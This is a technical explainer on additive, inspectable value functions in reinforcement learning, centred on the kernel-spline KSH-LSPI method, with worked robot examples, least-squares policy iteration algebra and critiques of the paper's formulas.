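# Additive value functions in reinforcement learning: inspecting each feature's contribution, and what it costs

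## What does it mean to write a value function as a sum of feature terms?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step, a system observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation. A learning algorithm uses the record of these steps to find a way of acting that earns a high total reward over time. Many of these algorithms estimate a value function, a formula for the long-run reward expected from each available action, and then take the action with the highest estimate.

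Current systems often compute that estimate with a neural network, which takes in every measurement and returns a number for each action. Nobody can tell from that number how much a patient's age or a robot's battery level contributed to it. An additive value function computes the estimate by adding terms that each depend on one or two measurements. A person can plot the whole model, drawing each one-measurement term as a curve and each two-measurement term as a heatmap. *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model of this kind for recommendations to patients recovering from spine surgery, where clinicians need to examine a policy before anyone follows it.

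### A small decision problem

Suppose a battery-powered robot delivers parcels in a warehouse. At each step its controller chooses between two *actions*, "work" (fetch the next parcel) and "recharge" (drive to the charger). The choice depends on the *state*, which here consists of two *features*, the battery charge, $s_1$, and the distance to the charger in aisles, $s_2$. The *reward* is one point for each delivered parcel and minus several points if the battery runs out. After each action the state changes, partly by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process.

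Later rewards count for less than immediate ones because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel delivered three steps from now is worth about 0.73 points. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. A mild discount has little effect over short delays. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also think of $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ means a horizon of roughly ten steps.

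A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s, a\right].$$

Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum of the same kind, one step later. This gives the *Bellman equation*, in which $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $s'$ the next state:

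$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, E\left[Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\right].$$

If the robot is three aisles from the charger with half a battery, work might earn 1 point now and lead to states in which Q averages 5.0. Then Q for work is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5. Learning algorithms rely on this identity because it relates the unknown long-run value to what a log of past behaviour records: the state, action, reward and next state.

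A *greedy* policy picks the action with the highest Q. If Q is the highest expected return any policy can achieve, the greedy policy is optimal. Much of reinforcement learning therefore consists of estimating Q well. The form of that estimate determines what a person can inspect.

### From one weight to one curve to pairs

With a handful of states, Q fits in a table. Ten features with ten levels each would already need ten billion rows per action, so practical methods fit a formula instead. The simplest formula gives each feature one weight per action:

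$$Q(s,a) = c_a + \sum_j w_{j,a}\, s_j.$$

The textbook section *RL with Generalization* describes a linear Q-function for a game with monsters, walls and prizes. Its features describe the state and the action together, so a single set of weights serves all actions. After one training run, the learned function began 2.0 − 1.0F₁ − 0.4F₂ − 1.3F₃. The feature F₁ equals 1 if the action would probably take the player to a place where a monster could appear, F₂ marks a step into a wall, and F₃ marks a step towards a prize. The weight of −1.3 is only part of what a prize contributes, because the full list also has a feature for a prize ahead while the player is damaged and another for a prize ahead while the player is undamaged. Someone who looked at −1.3 without considering these overlapping features would conclude that prizes are bad.

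A single weight also forces a straight line. For the robot, going from 20% to 50% charge probably matters a good deal more than going from 50% to 80%, and no weight can express that. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, removed this restriction for regression models in general. They replaced each product of weight and feature with a smooth function of the feature, let the data determine its shape, and standardised each function to average zero. The word "generalised" refers to a fixed transformation of the output, the link function: for a yes-or-no outcome, the sum of curves can give the log-odds instead of the probability. Q can take any real value and needs no such transformation, so a generalised additive model (GAM) for Q is simply

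$$Q(s,a) = c_a + \sum_j f_{j,a}(s_j).$$

Each $f_{j,a}$ is a *main effect*, the curve for one feature under one action. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. The paper considers cases with far more features than recorded trajectories or time points.

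A GAM still cannot represent interactions between features. The robot's almost empty battery is harmless next to the charger and dangerous five aisles away, but in a GAM the gain from extra charge is the same at every distance. In a linear model, the designer can add a feature that combines others. The monster game has one that equals 1 only if the player is damaged *and* the step leads towards a possible monster, which is the product of two simpler features. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) instead added learned functions of two features to the GAM. They argued that the model stays readable because each added function can be drawn as a heatmap.

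In their example, $\log(x_1^2 x_3) + x_2 x_3$, only $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact. The logarithm contains both $x_1$ and $x_3$, but it equals $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, the sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_3$.

With pairwise terms, the additive action-value function becomes

$$Q(s,a) = c_a + \sum_j f_{j,a}(s_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk,a}(s_j, s_k).$$

The number of possible pairwise terms grows quickly. Ten features give 45 pairs per action and fifty give 1,225, which is more than anyone will look at. Lou and colleagues dealt with this by ranking the pairs and keeping only a few. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues keep only the pairs that contain one chosen feature, which they call the *candidate variable* $x$:

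$$Q(s,a,x) = g_a(x) + \sum_j f_{j,a}(s_j, x).$$

Here $g_a$ is the main effect of the candidate variable $x$, and each $f_{j,a}$ describes how the contribution of feature $j$ changes with $x$. At any fixed value of $x$, the model reduces to an ordinary GAM in the remaining features. The candidate variable can be a patient's age or the number of days since surgery. It can also be a continuous action, such as a daily step target, in which case one set of functions covers all actions.

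Other sums in reinforcement learning are also called "additive", but they don't necessarily give a curve per feature. Some have one term per type of reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a strategy game with six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and displayed Q as six bars, one per type. Each bar came from a neural network that took in the whole map, so the bars alone don't show what any one feature contributed. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that a sum over reward types is exact whenever the reward is itself a weighted sum, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits it further by when each reward arrives. For teams of agents, *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative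 Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) uses a sum with one term per agent. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that each such term is strictly a utility, not a value function, because it does not by itself estimate an expected return. Kernel methods, such as one by Xu, Hu and Lu (2007) that Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues cite as a predecessor, sum over stored data points. Each point contributes according to its similarity to the current state and action, which usually depends on all the features together.

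### How the components settle a choice

The following components for the robot are invented. Each curve averages zero over its three levels.

| Component | Level | Work | Recharge | Work minus recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 5.0 | 3.4 | +1.6 |
| Charge | 20% | −2.0 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Charge | 50% | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Charge | 80% | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Distance | 1 aisle | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
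| Distance | 3 aisles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distance | 5 aisles | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 |

At 50% charge and three aisles away, Q for work is 5.0 + 0.5 + 0.0 = 5.5, as in the Bellman calculation above. At 20% charge and one aisle away, Q is 5.0 − 2.0 + 0.6 = 3.6 for work and 3.4 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 4.0 for recharge, so a greedy policy recharges. At the same charge but five aisles away, Q is 2.4 for work and 2.2 for recharge, so the robot keeps working.

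The greedy choice depends only on the sign of the difference between the two Qs, and that difference is itself additive:

$$Q(s,\text{work}) - Q(s,\text{recharge}) = (c_{\text{work}} - c_{\text{recharge}}) + \sum_j \left[f_{j,\text{work}}(s_j) - f_{j,\text{recharge}}(s_j)\right].$$

In the distance rows, both curves fall because being far from the charger lowers the value of either action. Greater distance still pushes the choice towards work, because it lowers the value of recharging by more. Adding the same steep curve to both actions would change every Q-value without changing any decision. To see what drives a policy, one therefore has to plot the differences between actions. The curves for a single action show how good or bad the situation is if the robot takes that action.

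The policy is poor because it keeps the robot working when it is far from the charger and nearly out of power. A pairwise term for charge and distance can fix this. For work, the term is −0.8 at 20% charge and five aisles, +0.8 at 20% and one aisle, the same values with the signs reversed at 80%, and zero everywhere else. At 20% charge and five aisles, Q for work drops from 2.4 to 1.6, below the 2.2 for recharging. At one aisle, it rises from 3.6 to 4.4, above the 4.0 for recharging. The term reverses both decisions at low charge without changing any main effect.

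### Centring and the functional ANOVA decomposition

Many different sets of components give the same Q. Adding 2 to the robot's charge curve and subtracting 2 from its distance curve shifts the two plots in opposite directions but leaves every sum unchanged. *Centring* removes this freedom by shifting each component so that its average is zero over a stated distribution of states, and adding the subtracted averages to the constant. Zhao and colleagues centre the components over a reference distribution, such as the states that a policy visits.

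Each contribution is measured from an average, so it depends on the distribution used to compute that average. The table above gives the three charge levels equal weight. Suppose instead that the robot spends 10% of its time at 20% charge, 30% at 50% and 60% at 80%. The charge curve for work then averages 0.85, so centring lowers the whole curve by that amount and raises the constant to 5.85. A 50% charge, which contributed +0.5 before, now contributes −0.35. The shape of the curve and all the values of Q stay the same.

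Pairwise terms bring a second kind of freedom, because a main effect can be written as part of a pairwise term. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The expression $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ has two main effects and a product, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which has a product and a constant but no separate main effects. Centring each term as a whole does not remove this freedom.

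The *functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition* splits a function into a constant, main effects, pairwise terms and sometimes terms in three or more features. Each term must average zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. If a pairwise term is written as a table, every row and column must therefore average zero. Each pairwise term then contains only what the main effects cannot express. Lengerich and colleagues note that the decomposition is unique as long as the distribution of the features is not degenerate.

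Take $2s_1s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and each equals 0 or 1 with probability one half. The function is 2 if both features are 1 and 0 in the other three cases, so its average, the constant, is 1/2. If $s_1 = 1$, the average over $s_2$ is 1, and if $s_1 = 0$ it is 0. Subtracting the constant leaves +1/2 and −1/2, so the main effect of $s_1$ is $s_1 - 1/2$. By symmetry the main effect of $s_2$ is $s_2 - 1/2$. What remains is

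$$2s_1s_2 - \tfrac12 - \left(s_1 - \tfrac12\right) - \left(s_2 - \tfrac12\right) = 2s_1s_2 - s_1 - s_2 + \tfrac12 = 2\left(s_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(s_2 - \tfrac12\right),$$

and so

$$2s_1s_2 = \tfrac12 + \left(s_1 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(s_2 - \tfrac12\right) + 2\left(s_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(s_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Constant | Main effect of $s_1$ | Main effect of $s_2$ | Pairwise term | Sum |
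|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +½ | −½ | −½ | +½ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | +½ | −½ | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +½ | +½ | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +½ | +½ | +½ | +½ | 2 |

The formula contains two main effects, each as large as the interaction, although it looks like a pure interaction. The pairwise term is positive if the features agree and negative if they differ, and without it the sum would be off by ½ in every row. Lengerich and colleagues work through the same function at half the size, which is the logical AND of two features, and find that logical OR has the same interaction with the opposite sign. AND and OR also have different constants, but their main effects are the same.

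They also give a procedure, called purification, for models that are already fitted. Starting from a pairwise table, it subtracts the mean of each row and adds it to one main effect, then does the same with the columns and the other main effect, and finally moves the means of the main effects into the constant. For $2s_1s_2$ the row means are 0 and 1. Subtracting them leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −1 and +1 in the second. The column means are now −½ and +½, and subtracting those leaves the pairwise column of the table above. With equal weights, one pass is enough. With correlated features, subtracting the column means can make the row means nonzero again, so the procedure repeats, and they prove a bound on the leftover that halves at every iteration. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies the same algorithm to decision-tree ensembles and describes a version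 that weights each cell by its share of the data.

These weights affect the main effects as well as the zero line. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are still independent but each equals 1 with probability 0.9, the same function $2s_1s_2$ has a constant term of 1.62, and switching either feature from 0 to 1 raises its main effect by 1.8 instead of 1. When both features are 1, the pairwise term contributes 0.02 instead of 0.5. Two analysts who decompose the same Q over different sets of states will draw main effects with different slopes, and both sets of plots will be correct.

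## How are kernels and splines used to fit such a sum?

The robot's components in the tables above were invented. A real model has to estimate them from a log of past behaviour. The log never contains Q itself, so the fitting method looks for curves whose sum satisfies the Bellman equation on the logged records as nearly as the model allows. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues do this by adapting least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), an older algorithm that works for any model that is linear in its coefficients. They call their fitting step KSH-LSTDQ and the complete algorithm KSH-LSPI. KSH stands for "kernel-sieve hybrid", and LSTDQ for least-squares temporal-difference learning of Q. In statistics, a sieve approximates an unknown curve by combining a limited number of simple ones.

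### Least-squares policy iteration

LSPI alternates between estimating Q for the current policy and replacing that policy with the greedy policy for that estimate. Most of the computation is in the estimation step, which models Q as $Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^T\beta$, where $\phi$ is a list of functions chosen by the designer and $\beta$ is the list of unknown coefficients.

The *Bellman operator* takes any guess at Q and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with that guess. It leaves the true Q unchanged. Applied to a guess from the model class, it usually returns a function that the model can't reproduce with any coefficients, so LSPI projects that function back onto the class by fitting the model to it with least squares. LSPI looks for coefficients that stay the same after applying the operator and then projecting.

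In a two-step example, a delivery robot has no choice of action. In position A it earns nothing and moves to position B, where it earns one point and the run ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The model has one coefficient, $w$, and one feature, which equals 1 in A and 2 in B, so its values are $w$ and $2w$ and cannot match both true values. The iteration starts at $w = 0$. The Bellman operator returns 0 for A and 1 for B, and projecting these onto the model by least squares gives $w = (1 \times 0 + 2 \times 1)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 0.4$. The model's value for B is now 0.8, so the operator returns 0.72 for A and 1 for B, and the projection gives $w = 0.544$. The next round gives 0.596, and the sequence converges to 0.625.

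Nobody needs to run these rounds. As *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2012) explains, finding the fixed point of the projected operator is equivalent to solving a system of linear equations, $A\beta = b$. Let $\Phi$ have one row $\phi(s,a)^T$ per record, let $\Phi'$ have the corresponding row for the next state and the action that the policy would take there, and let $R$ list the rewards. Then

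$$A = \Phi^T(\Phi - \gamma\Phi'), \qquad b = \Phi^T R.$$

In the delivery example, $A = 1 \times (1 - 1.8) + 2 \times 2 = 3.2$ and $b = 2$, which gives 0.625 directly.

This is not the model's closest fit to the true value function. A third reasonable criterion, minimizing the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation without projection, gives an answer different from both.

| Criterion | $w$ | Value of A | Value of B |
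|---|---|---|---|
| True values | | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Closest fit to the true values | 0.580 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Fixed point of the projected operator | 0.625 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Smallest Bellman residual | 0.431 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The first criterion can't be used in practice because it requires the true values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, compares the other two. It reports that minimising the Bellman residual can be more stable, but that the fixed point often leads to better policies, even though it can be arbitrarily far from optimal. *Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm* (2013) lists what a good estimate needs: a model class that comes close to the true value function, a fixed point close to the best member of that class (heavier discounting helps here), and enough data to estimate the equations. Splines help bring the model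 class closer to the true value function, but they need more data.

LSPI also allows off-policy evaluation, because the logged action determines the row of $\Phi$ while the policy being evaluated determines the row of $\Phi'$. The data can come from any sequence of actions with enough variety, as *Finite-time Analysis of Approximate Policy Iteration for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019) points out for a control problem with a known linear form. This is the main attraction for a hospital or warehouse with an archive of old decisions.

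### From components to spline coefficients

The original algorithm leaves the choice of $\phi$ to the designer. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues identify wrong choices of $\phi$ and large numbers of features as its main weaknesses. Their model, $g_a(x) + \sum_j f_{j,a}(s_j, x)$, does not fix the shape of any component in advance. But each $f_{j,a}$ is an unknown surface, and the linear equations above can only be solved for a list of coefficients.

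The first step towards such a list is to hold the candidate variable $x$ at one value, $z$. The main effect $g_a(z)$ is then a single number, $\alpha_{a,z}$, and each surface becomes a curve in one feature. The second step is to build each curve from B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. Each bump is nonzero only over a short stretch of the feature's range. Neighbouring bumps overlap, and the heights of all the bumps add to 1 at every point.

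The simplest B-splines are triangular. Five of them can span the robot's charge scale, with peaks at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At 40% charge, the triangle with its peak at 25% has height 0.4, the one with its peak at 50% has height 0.6, and the others are zero. If those two nonzero triangles have coefficients of −0.5 and +0.5, the curve at 40% equals 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Changing the coefficient of the last triangle changes the curve only between 75% and 100%. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues use quadratic or cubic pieces, which give curves without corners.

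They centre each spline by subtracting its average over all the records. Every curve then averages zero over the log. Writing $\varphi_{j\ell}$ for the centred spline number $\ell$ of feature $j$, the model at $x = z$ is

$$Q(s,a,z) \approx \alpha_{a,z} + \sum_j \sum_{\ell} \varphi_{j\ell}(s_j)\,\beta_{j\ell;a,z}.$$

With five splines for each of the nine features other than the candidate variable, this takes 45 coefficients and a constant, so 46 parameters per action and 92 for two actions. The constant is the model's average Q when $x$ equals $z$ and the other features take the values found in the whole log, including combinations that rarely occur when $x = z$.

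### Kernel weights around one value

Few records have $x$ exactly equal to $z$, so the fit at $z$ also has to use nearby records. A *kernel* gives each record a weight that falls with the distance between its $x$ and $z$, and the *bandwidth* $h$ determines how fast. With a Gaussian kernel and $h = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a record at distance 0.05 gets 61% of the weight of a record at $z$, one at distance 0.1 gets 14%, and one at 0.15 gets about 1%. If 1,000 records are spread evenly over the scale, their total weight equals that of about 125 records at $z$. A wider bandwidth uses more data but blurs differences between neighbouring values of $x$.

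These weights enter through the projection, which ordinary LSPI already weights. *Randomised Bayesian Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2019) writes the projection with a diagonal matrix containing the distribution over states and actions, so common state-action pairs count for more. KSH-LSTDQ puts a diagonal matrix of kernel weights, $W_z$, in the same position. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues took the combination of kernels and splines from a regression method by Lu, Kolar and Liu.

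For a current guess $\beta$, the weighted least-squares fit to the output of the Bellman operator has the coefficients

$$u = (\Phi^T W_z \Phi)^{-1}\,\Phi^T W_z\,(R + \gamma\Phi'\beta).$$

At the fixed point $u = \beta$. Multiplying both sides by $\Phi^T W_z \Phi$ and collecting the terms in $\beta$ gives

$$\underbrace{\Phi^T W_z(\Phi - \gamma\Phi')}_{A_z}\,\beta = \underbrace{\Phi^T W_z R}_{b_z}.$$

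This is the LSPI system with weights. (A full set of centred B-splines adds up to zero at every point, so $A_z$ has no inverse until one drops a spline per feature or adds a penalty. The fitted curves are not affected by this, only their coefficients.)

In these equations, the same $\beta$, which belongs to $z$, multiplies both $\Phi$ and $\Phi'$. The system therefore values the next state as if the candidate variable were still near $z$, even if it has moved. Suppose the reward equals $x$, and $x$ is 1 now but drops to 0 for good after this step. The true value is 1, but with $\gamma = 0.5$, a local model that consists only of a constant solves $\alpha = 1 + 0.5\alpha$ and returns 2.

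If $x$ never changed, 2 would be correct. So the shortcut is exact for a fixed trait, such as a patient's sex, and nearly exact for age over a few weeks. It is doubtful for the robot's charge, which drops with every delivery. An implementation could instead look up the coefficients for the new value of $x$, but this would link the equations for different values of $z$, and the printed algorithm solves those equations one at a time.

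### The group penalty and its update

The equivalent of 125 records is not much for 92 coefficients. The method therefore adds a *group penalty*, which treats all the coefficients of one curve as a unit:

$$\lambda \sum_a \Big(\sqrt{m}\,|\alpha_a| + \sum_j \lVert \beta_{j;a} \rVert \Big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of splines per feature, $\lVert \beta_{j;a} \rVert$ is the length of the coefficient vector for feature $j$ under action $a$ (the square root of the sum of squares), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The factor $\sqrt{m}$ makes the constant comparable in scale to the groups of $m$ coefficients.

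The algorithm picks a feature at random, updates its coefficients under each action and repeats until the coefficients stop changing. An update has two parts. The first computes, for every record, the gap between the model's value and the Bellman target, and moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the gap:

$$v = \beta_{j;a} - \mu\,\Phi_{j;a}^T W_z\big((\Phi - \gamma\Phi')\beta - R\big),$$

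where $\mu$ is the step size and $\Phi_{j;a}$ contains the columns of $\Phi$ that belong to this curve. The second part is *soft thresholding*, which shortens the vector by a fixed amount $t$ and sets it to zero if it is shorter than that:

$$\mathcal{U}_t(v) = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\,\max(0, \lVert v \rVert - t).$$

The vector (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 reduces it to (0.18, 0.24), which keeps the shape of the curve and flattens it by 40%. A threshold of 0.6 removes the whole curve. The penalty applies to each action separately, so a feature can drop out of the model for "recharge" but stay in for "work".

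The threshold is worth checking before implementing this method. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues print it as $\lambda/\mu$, but the usual formula for a step of size $\mu$ is $\lambda\mu$, and presumably their code uses that. In one set of simulations they used $\lambda = 5$ and $\mu = 0.001$. With those values, the usual formula gives a threshold of 0.005, while the printed one gives 5,000, which would set nearly everything to zero.

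The convergence theory cited for randomised coordinate descent does not guarantee that these updates converge to a solution of the penalised equations. That theory is about minimising a function, and in ordinary regression such updates descend a loss function. Here the matrix $A_z$ is generally not symmetric, because the rows for the next states differ from the rows for the current ones, and then no quadratic loss has $A_z\beta - b_z$ as its gradient. The procedure can still converge to a solution without that guarantee.

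The penalty acts most strongly where data are scarce. $A_z$ and $b_z$ are sums over weighted records, so they shrink when few records lie near $z$, while $\lambda$ stays the same. For example, in a model with only a constant, a discount of zero, an average reward of 5 and a penalty of 20 on the constant, the estimate is $5 - 20/W$, where $W$ is the total weight of the records. The estimate is 4.8 when $W$ is 100, 3 when $W$ is 10, and 0 when $W$ is 4.

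Whether zero is a cautious guess depends on the sign of the rewards. Shrinkage makes unfamiliar situations look poor if rewards are positive. If all rewards are negative, as with a negated pain score, zero is the best possible value, so an action with little data can look better than it is. Leaving the constant out of the penalty, as most regression methods do, would remove much of this distortion, although a constant estimated from very few records would be noisy.

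### Joining the grid and improving the policy

A single run of the algorithm gives the model at one value of $x$, so drawing curves requires a run at every point of a grid $z_1, \dots, z_M$. Joining the constants $\alpha_{a,z}$ gives the main effect $g_a$, and stacking the curves for feature $j$ gives the surface $f_{j,a}$, viewable as a heatmap. With 92 coefficients per grid point, 20 grid points give 1,840 coefficients. The fitting does not link the coefficients at neighbouring grid points, so the surfaces look smooth along $x$ only because neighbouring fits share most of their records.

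The heatmap for feature $j$ contains the feature's main effect as well as its interaction with $x$, because the curve at each grid point averages zero over the feature, but the surface at a fixed feature value need not average zero over $x$. If distance to the charger lowered the value of work by the same amount at every charge level, the heatmap for distance would still show a strong gradient, even though the two features would not interact. Subtracting the surface's average over the grid isolates the interaction, as in the purification procedure of Lengerich and colleagues.

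The penalty also applies separately at each grid point, so a feature can contribute at low charge and contribute nothing at high charge, which would leave a flat band in the heatmap. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues list this selection of relevant regions as an advantage of the method. However, a flat band may appear either because the feature does not matter there or because there are too few records to overcome the penalty.

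KSH-LSPI repeats these fits to improve the policy. It starts from an arbitrary policy or from the one that produced the log, and estimates Q at every grid point. For each next state in the log, it finds the action with the highest estimate, using the fit whose $z$ is nearest to the state's value of $x$. It uses these actions to build a new $\Phi'$ and repeats the fitting. In their simulated comparison with neural networks, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues used a grid of 100 points and at most three rounds.

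Errors in Q carry over to the greedy policy. The KSH-LSPI paper acknowledges that estimates from a fixed log tend to be too high for actions the log rarely contains, and that a rule that always picks the highest estimate will favor those actions. It suggests keeping the new policy close to the old one, or starting from a policy that reflects what physicians would do. KSH-LSPI allows the second but has no mechanism for the first.

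### A feature or a continuous action as the candidate

If the candidate variable is a state feature, such as the robot's charge, the actions are discrete and each has its own main effect and surfaces. This suits someone who wants to know how a particular feature changes the value of each action.

If the candidate is a continuous action, such as a driving speed, the model becomes $Q(s,a) = g(a) + \sum_j f_j(s_j, a)$. The curve $g$ shows how value varies with the amount, averaged over the states in the log, and each surface $f_j$ shows how one feature changes the effect of the amount. The earlier example needs only 46 coefficients per grid point, or 920 for 20 points. To choose an action, the policy computes $Q$ for the current state at every grid point and picks the point with the highest value, so it can only recommend amounts on the grid.

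The frozen candidate variable is a more serious problem in this version. The rows of $\Phi'$ contain only the splines of the next state, so the policy does not appear in the printed equations. The fixed point at $z$ is then the value of repeating an action close to $z$ at every step, and further policy improvement would change nothing. Yet Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues present separate fits for the original and the improved policy in the continuous case, so their code may treat the next action differently than the formulas do.

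The model contains only the pairs that include the candidate variable, so with ten features it covers nine of the 45 pairs. Suppose the robot's state also included the weight of its parcel. With charge as the candidate, the model can represent how charge interacts with distance and with weight, but it has no term for the interaction between distance and weight. If a heavy parcel matters more on a long trip, whatever the charge, the model will spread that effect over its other components or miss it.

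Making distance the candidate adds that pair and removes the pair for charge and weight. This produces a different model, with its own estimates of Q and possibly a different greedy action in the same state. A set of plots showing the main effects of charge, distance and weight may therefore come from three separate models. Their values cannot be added up to show how any one policy chose an action.

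### Recovering known curves

To test whether the estimated curves are right, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues simulated a problem in which the true curves are known. It has two actions, chosen at random, and a reward that depends on only two of the features. In the earlier version of their paper, the first feature adds $5s_1^2 + 5$ to the reward for action 1 and the second adds $5\sin(s_2^2) + 5$. For action 0, they add $5 - 2s_1^3$ and $4s_2 - 5$. Action 0 raises every feature by 0.1 on average and action 1 lowers every feature by 0.1 on average, with random noise added at each step. Because the features do not influence each other and the choice of action does not depend on them, the true Q for each action is the sum of a function of $s_1$ and a function of $s_2$. Averaging over many simulated trajectories gives both functions directly.

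They then fitted one model with $s_1$ as the candidate variable and another with $s_2$, and compared each estimated main effect with its simulated counterpart. The discount factor was 0.5. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues published the final version in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025, and the settings differ between versions:

| Version | Trajectories of ten steps | Features | Bandwidths |
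|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1,000 | 5 | 0.001 and 0.01 |
| 2025 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 and 0.1 |

The later test uses a tenth as many records, with bandwidths ten times wider. If the candidate variable were spread evenly over a range of length 1 and the kernel were Gaussian, each fit in either version would use the equivalent of about 25 records at the narrow bandwidth and about 250 at the wide one. With ten features and five splines each, each fit would have to estimate 92 coefficients, so the estimates at the narrow bandwidth would depend heavily on the penalty.

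Where observations were plentiful, the estimated main effects generally had the right shape. The wider bandwidth made them smoother. The estimates of the more complicated function, that of $s_2$, were slightly biased. Towards the ends of each feature's range, where the simulation produced few observations, the penalty pulled the curves towards zero. A reader who saw only the curves could mistake this for a real decline in value at extreme states, so the published plots show the density of the observations in grey behind them.

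The test results are encouraging for the shapes of the effects but less informative about their heights. Centring moves the average contribution of $s_2$ into the constant, so the main effect of $s_1$ should match the true function only up to a vertical shift. The test is also fairly easy because the true function contains no interactions, so the surfaces only need to capture the main effect of the other relevant feature. In addition, the candidate variable changes by only about 0.1 per step, apart from noise, which limits the error from treating it as fixed.

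### The discount factor and the Bellman loss

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues also varied the estimator's settings one at a time, but their account of the discount factor is inconsistent. In the simulation section, they report that the Bellman loss (the remaining gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation) falls as the discount factor rises, yet they attribute this to instability, which one would expect to increase the loss. In the discussion section, they also write that higher discount factors make the estimates less stable.

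The algebra supports the claim about instability. In a model with only a constant, the estimate is the average reward divided by $1 - \gamma$. An error of 0.1 in the average reward therefore becomes an error in Q of 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The same algebra explains how the loss could fall while the estimates get worse. If every estimate of Q is too high by $c$, the left side of the Bellman equation is too high by $c$ and the right side by $\gamma c$, so the gap changes by only $(1-\gamma)c$. An error of 1 in Q adds 0.5 to the gap at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But chance differences between next states count for more at a higher discount factor and tend to raise the loss on individual records, so the net effect depends on the problem. The Bellman loss is therefore a poor way to compare fits across discount factors. A comparison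 with the simulated true values at each discount factor would have shown whether the estimates got worse.

Real data have no true values to compare against, so Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues chose the bandwidth, splines and penalty for their patient data at a discount factor of zero. Q is then the expected immediate reward, which can be checked directly against held-out records. They kept these settings for the final fits at 0.5, where a reward five steps ahead counts for about 3% of an immediate one. Settings that predict immediate reward well could perform much worse at a discount factor of 0.9, which implies a horizon of ten steps or more, because estimation errors accumulate and a candidate variable has more time to move away from $z$.

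## Which other models build action values from separate terms?

KSH-LSPI, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues' algorithm, uses a kernel only to weight each record in a fit. Other methods put the kernel into the formula for Q itself, which makes Q a sum over stored states or, with a different kernel, a sum of feature curves. Regression GAMs, boosted trees, if-then rules and small neural networks can also build Q from separate terms, and they differ in what a person can learn from each term.

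### Kernel expansions over stored states

The kernel-based least-squares policy iteration of Xu, Hu and Lu replaces the designer's list of functions in LSPI with similarities to stored data points. With stored states $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(N)}$ and separate weights for each action, the model is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{n} w_{n,a}\, k(s^{(n)}, s).$$

A common choice for the similarity $k$ is a Gaussian kernel:

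$$k(s,s') = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_j (s_j - s_j')^2/\ell_j^2\Big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the kernel's width along feature $j$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the features multiply within each term.

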